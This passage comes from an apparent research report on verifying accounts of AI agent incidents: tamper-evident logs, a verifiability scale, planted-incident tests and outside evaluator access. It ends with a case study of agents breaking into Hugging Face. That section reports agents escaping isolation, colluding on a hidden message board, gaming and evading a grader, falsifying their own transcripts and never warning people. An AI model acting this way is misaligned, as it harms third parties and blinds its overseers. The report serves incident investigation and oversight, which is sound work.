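They also planted failures in three synthetic scenarios and measured the precision (the share of search results that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant entries found) of an investigator's queries on each version. In the first scenario, a malicious instruction in a document led to a destructive action. A keyword search of the plain log for the guardrail check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.013. A search for the delegation returned 13 entries, with a precision of 0.077. With structured fields, all five queries reached 1.0 on both measures. In the second scenario, an agent acted on the live system by mistake, and structured fields raised precision from 0.5 to 1.0.

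The comparison favors the recorder because the recorder's designers planted the failures, wrote the queries and used a plain text log as the baseline. It still shows that separate fields for approvals and delegation can save an investigator a lot of sorting.

In the third scenario, two organizations disagreed about whether one had authorized an action by the other's agent. Every version of the log contained the answer, but only the anchored version let a neutral outsider verify it. Without an anchor, either organization could have prepared two logs, one with the approval and one without, and both would have passed the integrity checks, so the outsider would have had to trust one side's key or server.

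### Is a blockchain necessary?

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test any other kind of anchor, so their results show the value of an outside witness, not of a blockchain in particular. The same dispute could play out under several cheaper arrangements:

- **Exchanged roots.** The two organizations send each other signed roots every hour. If one later produces a rewritten log, the other can show the signed root that contradicts it. This works for the two of them, but a victim or regulator who received no roots has to rely on what they hand over.
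- **A timestamping service.** The service certifies that a root existed at a certain time. An organization could have two conflicting logs stamped and later present the more convenient one, unless the service publishes everything it stamps.
- **A transparency log.** This is a public list that its operator can only add to, like the one for website security certificates. Conflicting roots would both be visible, provided that somebody monitors the operator.
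- **A blockchain.** It publishes the roots in the same way without depending on one operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for parties that have not agreed on an intermediary beforehand. Even then, outsiders need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and somebody has to preserve the log, because the blockchain holds only the roots. Cost is a minor issue. With one root per 100 entries, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network, though $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

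Any independent witness would therefore be enough to detect later changes, provided that it receives the root before the dispute, neither side can alter its copy, and everyone can see the same root. To detect omissions, the witness has to observe the agent's actions. Banks, email gateways and cloud hosts already observe some of these actions, and model providers see every request that reaches the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside ledger exactly.

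In the Replit case, the model's provider may have been able to help check the account. Under the usual 30-day retention period, it would have kept its copy of the input before the command until about 17 August 2025. A provider's evidence is less convincing, though, when its own model is under suspicion.

### Checking a record offline

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier for outsiders who receive only a file and have no access to the systems that produced it. It covers agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating tasks between organizations. Software turns selected messages and events into records, links related ones, computes a root hash for the whole set and signs a receipt. The verifier first checks the receipt and the hashes. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as an agent using a capability it had not declared, only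 if those checks pass.

Alshammari and colleagues tested the verifier on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted condition. It identified all 120 conditions and the records involved, and raised no false alarms. However, the conditions closely matched the verifier's six rules, and all the runs took place on one laptop with one small model. Alshammari and colleagues did not systematically test altered files, and their receipt can't show whether the capture software missed an event or recorded it falsely.

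### Access to people and models

An outsider usually needs more than a file to learn why an agent acted as it did. On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

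The proposal covers questions about the behaviour and its cause. The questions about behaviour are which models were involved, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The questions about cause include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

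To check the account, outside investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish basic facts sooner. For comparison, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face intrusion (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

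Two developers have since announced standing access for evaluators. In October, Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

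The terms of outside review vary and have changed quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review of one of its risk reports, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it redacted nothing. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the October arrangement.

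| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto it or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like | No veto; can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Limited to an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

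OpenAI's pilots are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with his offer of "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet that commitment. Transluce's team has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and it considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

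A reviewer's right to disclose what was withheld matters because redaction can remove most of what a reader would want to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so and list which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgment, though they still can't check it.

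These arrangements are mainly for evaluating models and safety practices, not investigating incidents. They could still speed up an investigation, because the evaluators would already have accounts, equipment and some knowledge of the systems. But the company must agree to this access, whereas under Annex 13 a state investigates an air accident whether or not the airline agrees.

### A proposed scale

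No published scale covers everything from an organization's unsupported statement to a fully independent reconstruction. Nian and colleagues grade how well a record is protected against changes, but even a signed record can be incomplete. This report proposes five levels, based on what an outsider has to take on trust.

| Level | What the outsider has | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
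| 0 | The organization's account | All of it |
| 1 | Records that the organization supplies | That nobody altered them or left anything out |
| 2 | Those records, plus a matching root that an independent witness has held since before the dispute | That the records were true and complete when the harness wrote them |
| 3 | Those records, plus an independent witness's own record of the actions, with the two compared in both directions | That no action bypassed the witness, and that the organization's explanation of the cause is right |
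| 4 | Independently held records and access to the original model, from which the outsider has reproduced the causal chain | The witnesses, and that the model is the same one |

A log that only the organization has chained and signed is at level 1, because the organization could have rewritten it. Each link in the causal chain should have its own level, and the whole account should take the lowest of them. In the Replit case, Lemkin could see for himself that the records were gone, but the public's only evidence of the command is the agent's confession, so the public account is at level 0.

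The level an account needs depends on the claim it has to support. Level 1 may be enough for an operator deciding what to repair. Two companies in a dispute over liability need at least level 2. If a company says that its agent touched no other customer's data, it is claiming that no violation occurred, and the proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* implies that only level 3 or above could support that claim.

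An account's level can also depend on who is checking it. An evaluator might read all the records while the public receives a redacted summary. An organization should therefore state who checked the account and whether the organization could veto, redact or delay their report. Nobody has tested whether two people would assign the same levels to the same incident.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

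Companies have reasons not to open their records to everyone. Anthropic notes that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons are fairly weak for most records of a causal chain, because the tool calls, permissions and approvals in an ordinary incident reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

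Merkle trees also let an operator disclose only part of a log. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry under a separate key, so an operator can release three entries out of a thousand, and an auditor can confirm that they are genuine. The auditor should choose the entries, because the operator could otherwise release only favorable ones. Tool names and timestamps stay readable, so the auditor can use them to decide which entries to request.

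The objection is much stronger when the explanation depends on training data. Few developers would publish their training data, so the realistic option is to have an evaluator examine it and tell readers which conclusions rest on unpublished evidence.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with verification, because a second log creates another copy of personal data that could leak. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends storing only the fields needed to check the claim in the second log, and limiting access and retention. For the email rule, the gateway could store the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the message.

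Deleting data also limits what an outsider can check. An anchored root contains no message text, and the operator can make an encrypted entry unreadable by destroying the key material. An outsider could then still confirm that the entry had existed, but not what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this form of deletion satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

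Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company equipment and premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces this risk but leaves the company in control of the evaluators' tools.

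More companies will soon have to deal with these problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. It also cites Carly Tryens's argument that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

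Sometimes a report has to wait because it describes a flaw that attackers could still exploit. The delay is reasonable if the parties agree on an end date in advance. Otherwise, the company could keep extending the delay until it amounted to a veto.

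## How could an organization be tested before an incident?

Testers can stage a planted incident, a failure whose causes they know, and score the organization's investigation against the true causal chain. Real incidents have no known chain to compare against, so an outsider can check the links that a company reports but can't count the ones it missed.

### What existing tests measure

Many companies already run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. These test whether people know whom to call, but a discussion won't reveal whether the harness saved the model's input.

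Security firms face more realistic tests. MITRE (2024), a US research organization, imitated a China-based hacking group and a ransomware gang to test 11 companies that monitor their customers' networks. Red Canary, one of the participants, describes an earlier round as a closed-book test with a ten-step attack. Palo Alto Networks explains that MITRE timed detection by the timestamp on each company's first relevant email because the company couldn't change it afterwards.

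In a closer precedent from digital forensics, *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers a copy of a phone or a laptop disk from an invented case and 24 multiple-choice questions, any of which they could skip. Seventy-seven people finished the phone case and 102 finished the laptop case. The median score was 19 in both, and nobody answered all 24 questions correctly.

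Examiners were good at finding single items but much worse when an answer took several steps. Only 25 percent of them correctly answered a question about a deleted search term, though it was rated "basic". The question required them to recover the search terms, identify the one the user had deleted, and connect it to an app, and a causal chain requires many such steps.

Reliable tools don't solve this problem. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the more than 250 forensic tools tested worked with only minor anomalies. But in the laptop case, most commercial tools listed a file as a Korean document when it was actually a file that helps software recognize Korean documents, and 55 percent of examiners answered that question wrongly.

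For agents, the fourth level of Solozobov's maturity model requires an organization to test its records against a set of questions and mark each one pass or fail. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a test with planted failures, but they acknowledge that no independent responders took part.

### Planting an incident

The test proposed here combines these practices. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Testers build a copy of the deployment and plant this chain:

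1. Six weeks earlier, an administrator let the agent's account edit suppliers' bank details.
2. An employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices.
3. One supplier has used an old template, which lists the bank account of a former subsidiary.
4. The harness condenses the conversation and drops the rule that staff must confirm new bank details by phone.
5. The agent replaces the supplier's bank details with the ones on the invoice.
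6. The agent pays €40,000 to the former subsidiary.

The chain includes no attacker, although investigators may well suspect one.

The copy should have the same harness, log settings and retention periods as the real deployment, but use invented data and a simulated bank. Testers will probably want extra logs for their own use, and they have to keep these from the investigators.

Testers control the conditions but not the agent's choices, so they may have to run the scenario several times before the agent makes the payment. They also have to check that each planted condition mattered in the run they use. If they restore the missing rule just before step 5 and the agent still changes the bank details as often as before, the lost rule wasn't a cause and doesn't belong in the answer key. Once the key is final, they should send its hash to an outsider so that nobody can change the key undetected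 to fit the investigators' answer.

The test alert should come through the company's normal monitoring, sometimes at an inconvenient hour. SANS, a security training company, describes a July 2026 attack by an AI agent in which the alerts had the wrong severity and reached nobody on call over the weekend. Testers who phone the investigators directly would miss this weakness. Timing starts when the alert fires, whether or not anyone reads it.

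Investigators get only the records, tools and contacts they would normally have. If a vendor holds some of the evidence, the investigators should have to request it in the usual way, because the wait counts toward the reconstruction time. A few other people need to know about the test so they can stop the investigators from notifying a regulator or a real customer, and can recognize a real incident if one begins during the test.

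### Scoring the account

The investigators email each version of their account to the testers, which gives every version a timestamp that the company can't change. In the example, they send three:

| Time after the alert | True links found | Claimed links that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 70 hours | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 190 hours | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

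The first account gives a forged invoice as the cause. The second corrects this but states that the model ignored the rule about phone calls, when the rule was no longer in its input. A company that believed this one false link might replace the model and keep the faulty harness. The account first contains every true link and no false ones at 190 hours, so that is the time to a correct chain. A link that investigators mark "unknown" counts as missing but not as false, so they gain nothing by guessing.

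A second team, from outside the company, then tries to reconstruct the incident from the exported evidence alone. In the example, it finds five of the six links. It can't establish how the agent got permission to edit bank details, because the export lacks the log of permission changes. The first team knew how only because it had asked the administrator.

The second team shouldn't see the first team's account or hear its suspicions. In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (Sunde and Dror, 2021), 53 examiners analysed the same evidence file about a leak of confidential information. They had four to five hours, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that contextual information biased what they observed and that consistency between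 them was low.

If examiners differ this much, the second team might miss a link that the export does support. Giving the same export to two outside teams helps testers tell whether a link was overlooked or is missing from the evidence, since a link that both teams miss is probably missing. Both teams can agree on a wrong chain, so testers should compare each team's chain with the answer key. A team's access also affects what it can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through the company that deployed the system, the model's provider and an outside regulator, and shows that each can support different conclusions.

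### Why the scores should stay separate

A combined score would hide differences that matter. Suppose one team finds all six true links but adds four false ones, and another finds four of the true links and adds no false ones. If the score is the average of the share of true links found and the share of reported links that are correct, the first team gets 80 percent and the second 83 percent. An engineer looking for everything that might need fixing would probably prefer the first account, while a court would prefer the second.

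Two questions from the laptop case show the same problem with real examiners:

| Question | Correct | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation size of a program | 19% | 17% | 65% |
| How often a program was in "focus" | 12% | 79% | 9% |

Few people answered either question correctly. Most of those who missed the first admitted they had no answer, while most of those who missed the second gave a wrong one. Anyone relying on their reports would have been misled far more often on the second question.

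Time should also stay separate, because a team can finish faster by guessing. The second team's result should be reported separately because it measures the exported evidence more than the first team's skill.

### Proposed targets

The times below follow the legal deadlines but run from the first alert. The verifiability levels come from the proposed scale, from 0 (an unsupported statement) to 4 (a fully independent reconstruction). All the thresholds are proposals, and nobody has calibrated them.

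| Time after the alert | What the account should establish | True links found | Claimed links that are false | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Which agent acted, whether it can still act, the apparent harm, and whether an outsider may have steered it | No minimum | Not scored | Level 0 |
| 72 hours | The harmful tool calls, the credentials behind them, and who and what they affected | 50% | At most 25% | Level 1: the organization has exported its records |
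| 15 days | The sequence from the task to the harm | 80% | At most 10% | Level 2: a witness's earlier copy of the root matches |
| About one month | Why the agent acted, and which safeguards failed | 100% | None | Level 3: a witness's own record of the actions also matches |

The company in the example would meet all the targets for true and false links. It would fail on verifiability from 72 hours onward, because the exported records don't support the link about permissions and an account is rated at the level of its least verifiable link.

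Levels 2 and 3 depend on arrangements the organization makes before an incident. The later deadlines only give people time to compare the records. Level 4 isn't in the table because a full investigation could take months.

Many organizations would probably miss these targets at first, though 80 percent of links in 15 days may sound lenient. In the NIST study, the median examiner answered 79 percent of the questions correctly on cases designed to take about two hours, and the choices listed for each question included a correct answer.

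### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a test counts as a success if the investigators reach a fully correct chain within a month. If an organization succeeds in all of its n tests, the lowest success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

An organization that succeeds in only 74 percent of tests (0.05^(1/10)) would still have a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row.

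| Successes without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Failures make a high success rate much harder to demonstrate. Nine successes in ten tests support a success rate of only 61 percent, and an organization with one failure needs 93 tests in total to support a rate of 95 percent.

At one planted incident a month, 59 tests would take almost five years, and the company would probably have changed its models and harness several times by then. Testers can check individual records much more often. For example, a script could make the harness condense a conversation 59 times overnight and confirm each time that the log contains the model's exact input. That would be good evidence about the log, but it wouldn't test whether investigators can interpret it.

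The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the incidents the organization will face. Lyle and colleagues warn that error rates can mislead in digital forensics because software errors are usually systematic. In their hypothetical example, a faulty program produces the same hash for every file whose name starts with a dollar sign. They also describe a real case. In one configuration, the copying tool SafeBack 2.0 copied about 2.1 million of a disk's 17.9 million sectors and reported success.

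A harness could similarly save every input correctly except when one agent starts another. Fifty-nine successful tests with single agents would not reveal the fault. Varying the conditions is therefore a better use of a limited budget than repeating one scenario. The tests should include long conversations, subagents, evidence held by several vendors, and an incident that began before the oldest surviving log. SANS also suggests exercises with two serious incidents in the same week. Lyle and colleagues recommend retesting forensic tools after an upgrade, which also makes sense for a harness.

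### How the scores can mislead

An organization that knows the scenarios can rehearse them, so outside testers should draw each one at random from a large hidden pool and retire it after use. Wang and colleagues' system offers a way to refill the pool, because it turns verified incidents into testable claims and can rerun most of its web searches as new reports appear. Using hidden scenarios only once is a fairly strong countermeasure to rehearsal, provided that the testers don't also sell the organization its training.

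A company could also test only its best-documented agent, or only one type of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 agent-related events with InjecAgent, a security benchmark. All of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases start with an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve deployment surfaces. The registry also contains 92 safety failures with no attacker. A company that planted only attacks would never test whether its investigators recognize an ordinary mistake. Testers should choose from a list of all the company's agents and publish what share of them the tests cover. This countermeasure remains weak because it misses agents that employees have set up without telling anyone.

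Investigators may close a case as soon as they have a plausible story. In a planted incident, testers can catch this by checking the story against the answer key, and they keep the clock running until the chain is correct. They have to count abandoned tests as unfinished. In the NIST study, only 77 of the 394 people who registered for the phone case submitted answers, and nobody can tell how the rest would have done. Early closure is hard to detect in real incidents. An organization can have a second team reopen a random sample of closed cases, but both teams might make the same mistake.

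Some logs contain everything and are still almost useless. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, text searches of the plain log failed completely to recover the causal chain, but structured records of the same run made it possible. Human reports can have a similar problem. Sophos, which took part in MITRE's five-day test, says it sent 24 emails, while the other participants averaged more than 120 and some sent over 300. Sophos has an interest in presenting fewer emails as better, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which customers understood the attack. The best countermeasure is to give the second team a fixed time, such as two working days, and score only what it establishes by then, so that unusable extra records don't raise the score.

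The hardest problem is that planted incidents may be easier to reconstruct than real ones. Solozobov's synthetic scenarios with one agent working across systems scored 14 points higher for completeness than the three real incidents of the same type. Every synthetic run included a record of the agent's permissions, which was missing from all the public reports on the real incidents. Part of the gap may reflect how little the companies published, but testers could easily create a similar gap by building a test deployment with better records than the real one. Testers should copy the existing log settings without improving them, include irrelevant activity from ordinary work, and let some evidence expire before the alert.

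Organizations should also apply the same scoring sheet to real incidents and publish those results next to the test scores. The comparison will be rough, because a real incident has no answer key and investigators can only estimate how many links they missed. Even a long record of good test results is therefore weak evidence of how well an organization would reconstruct an incident unlike those the testers planted.

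## How well was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed?

Investigators of a real incident can compare their findings with those of people who worked from other evidence, even when there is no known correct account to check against. This was possible after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face investigated the traces the agents had left, and OpenAI investigated its own systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, then studied transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them. The intrusion is probably the most thoroughly documented agent incident so far.

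### What happened

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and intended the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The runs that led to the intrusion began on 7 July. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

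The agents all installed software through the same internal service and discovered that they could leave messages there, which let them discuss their tasks. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

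The agents also found a way onto the internet, and on 10 July one of them came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. From 11 to 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 workers, which process datasets for the site, and to download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

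### From one agent to 700

The public account of who had attacked Hugging Face kept changing for six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" and said the model behind it was unknown. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models and called its findings preliminary, in a statement excerpted in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*. Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), named OpenAI's models but still described the attacker as a single agent, according to the excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues put the number of attackers at about 700.

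These changes are material under the proposed test because they changed the answer to who acted. They also affect what needs fixing. If one agent had misbehaved, OpenAI could have concentrated on the model, but because hundreds of agents had recruited one another, it also had to close the channel they were using.

Hugging Face rebuilt the attackers' actions from logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs, which the agents had taken over as a staging point. Commands from hundreds of agents passing through the same sandbox would probably look like the work of one system, so Hugging Face was not careless in describing one agent. Separating the agents required the transcripts and the message board, which only OpenAI had.

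### How long the explanation took

Hugging Face's timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, places the first actions in the third-party sandbox, not in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production worker to 04:38 on 11 July. This is consistent with Hugging Face's report that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The harm to Hugging Face therefore began about two days after its timeline starts.

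Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, disclosed the intrusion three days later, and published the sequence of events 14 days after the cut-off. Its reconstruction time should be measured from somewhat before the cut-off because, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Hugging Face's AI security tools had connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

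OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The table compares its progress from then on with the proposed targets.

| Target | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: which agents acted, whether they can still act, the apparent harm | Began stopping the evaluation after about five and a half hours; found the link to Hugging Face the next day | Mostly met |
| 72 hours: the harmful actions, the credentials and the victims | Published preliminary findings on 21 July | Unclear |
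| 15 days: the sequence of events | Presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, after 17 days | Missed by two days |
| About one month: the agents' reasons and the failed safeguards | Published its technical report on 26 August, after 38 days | Missed by about a week |

The first result is only "mostly met" because OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model on 29 July. The later results may be slightly unfair to OpenAI because they rely on publication dates, and its staff may have known the answers sooner.

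The choice of alert makes a larger difference. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, found that agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. The service failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July, and an alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance, more than a week after their colleagues had found it.

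OpenAI published its explanation 52 days after the 5 July alert and 60 days after the 27 June alert. OpenAI could reasonably object that these alerts concerned earlier misbehaviour, before the July intrusion had begun. But they involved agents in the same evaluation abusing the same service in much the same way, and a company can always start timing at a late alert if it defines each incident narrowly enough. A fair summary would give both the 38 days from the alert that led to the discovery and the 60 days from the first alert about the same behaviour.

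Even the alert of 19 July was about a break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the one at Hugging Face. Agents running on a different unreleased model had broken in using material that earlier agents had left behind. Without this second break-in, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realize that its agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' recorded reasoning, and it estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging its own tool with hindsight, but many agents did acknowledge in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task. No agent warned a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

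### What the two companies' records showed together

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls OpenAI's discovery of its own role his favourite detail of the case.

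The match is strong evidence because each company had recorded these details before they compared records. Hugging Face had a record of what the attackers did to its systems but could not tell whose model the attackers were running on. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning but had not connected them with the intrusion in the news. Together, the records link a known set of agents to specific harms.

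They don't show that the two companies agree on every action. To check that, someone would have to sample actions from each company's records and look for them in the other's, and neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

### How much the investigators recovered

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the actions, or 44 percent, to 11 July. The percentage of actions recovered can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were in total. The agents sent requests through other online services, so the sandbox's logs probably missed some actions.

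Wijk and colleagues estimated how much of the agents' activity on the board their transcripts captured. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another 6, it found only the agent that was probably responsible, often because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's environment had erased part of it. It found neither for the last message. The researchers concluded that their transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity. The 95 percent confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86 to 97 percent.

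This estimate covers one message board. OpenAI's staff told the researchers that the board held at least 95 percent of the improvised communication through the package service, but agents also exchanged files elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit it. The researchers consider significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out. They also saw only one transcript from before 7 July, so their estimate provides little information about the period when staff missed the first alerts.

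OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers sampled messages and tried to trace them to these transcripts, most of the relevant activity seemed to be missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated the share it had supplied at roughly 30 percent, and then provided a set of 1,196 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first. The researchers learned only after receiving the new set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and that a word the researchers had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name.

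The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI stated that it could not recover these times within the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to order the main events, but they might not be accurate enough to show which of two agents acted first, particularly near the start or end of a transcript.

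Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. The known cases were small, obvious tests by agents trying to deceive the automated grader. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one agent known to have done this, and subtler changes would be harder to find. These agents could change what the harness's log recorded about them, which matters for any company that relies on such a log.

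OpenAI published its report on the same day as Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen it beforehand, and the two differ on several points:

- **Falsified records.** OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues saw altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The statements may refer to different logs.
- **Credentials.** OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials in the discovery of 10 July, and the researchers count two.
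- **Motive.** OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and that many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

The disagreement about motive is the most serious because it concerns a cause of the incident. If the researchers are right, hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to defeat a check that did not exist, and a clear statement of how OpenAI would score the tasks might have removed part of their reason for attacking. Both explanations rest on the agents' recorded reasoning, and nobody has reported rerunning the decisive steps with the agents' belief in the check corrected.

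The reconstruction also does not fully explain how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process killed them, but they do not know which one.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 events with leading models through their providers' commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. It reports that this took hours instead of the days such work usually takes, and that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other organizations to choose and test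 such a model before they need it. This is good advice, because time spent looking for a usable model after an alert adds to the reconstruction time.

Wijk and colleagues ran into the same problem inside OpenAI, where filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their work until the company gave them a version without those filters. An investigator without the provider's cooperation would have had to find another model.

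The evidence was hard to analyze even for a model that was willing to read it. According to SANS, Hugging Face's responders had to work through events cluttered with agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware. Hugging Face says its analysis separated real damage from decoys, but its disclosure gives no error rate. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline among the responses that worked, but that does not show how accurate the timeline was.

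Wijk and colleagues are more open about errors. One of their AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had disguised it with a harmless description. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the analysts but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

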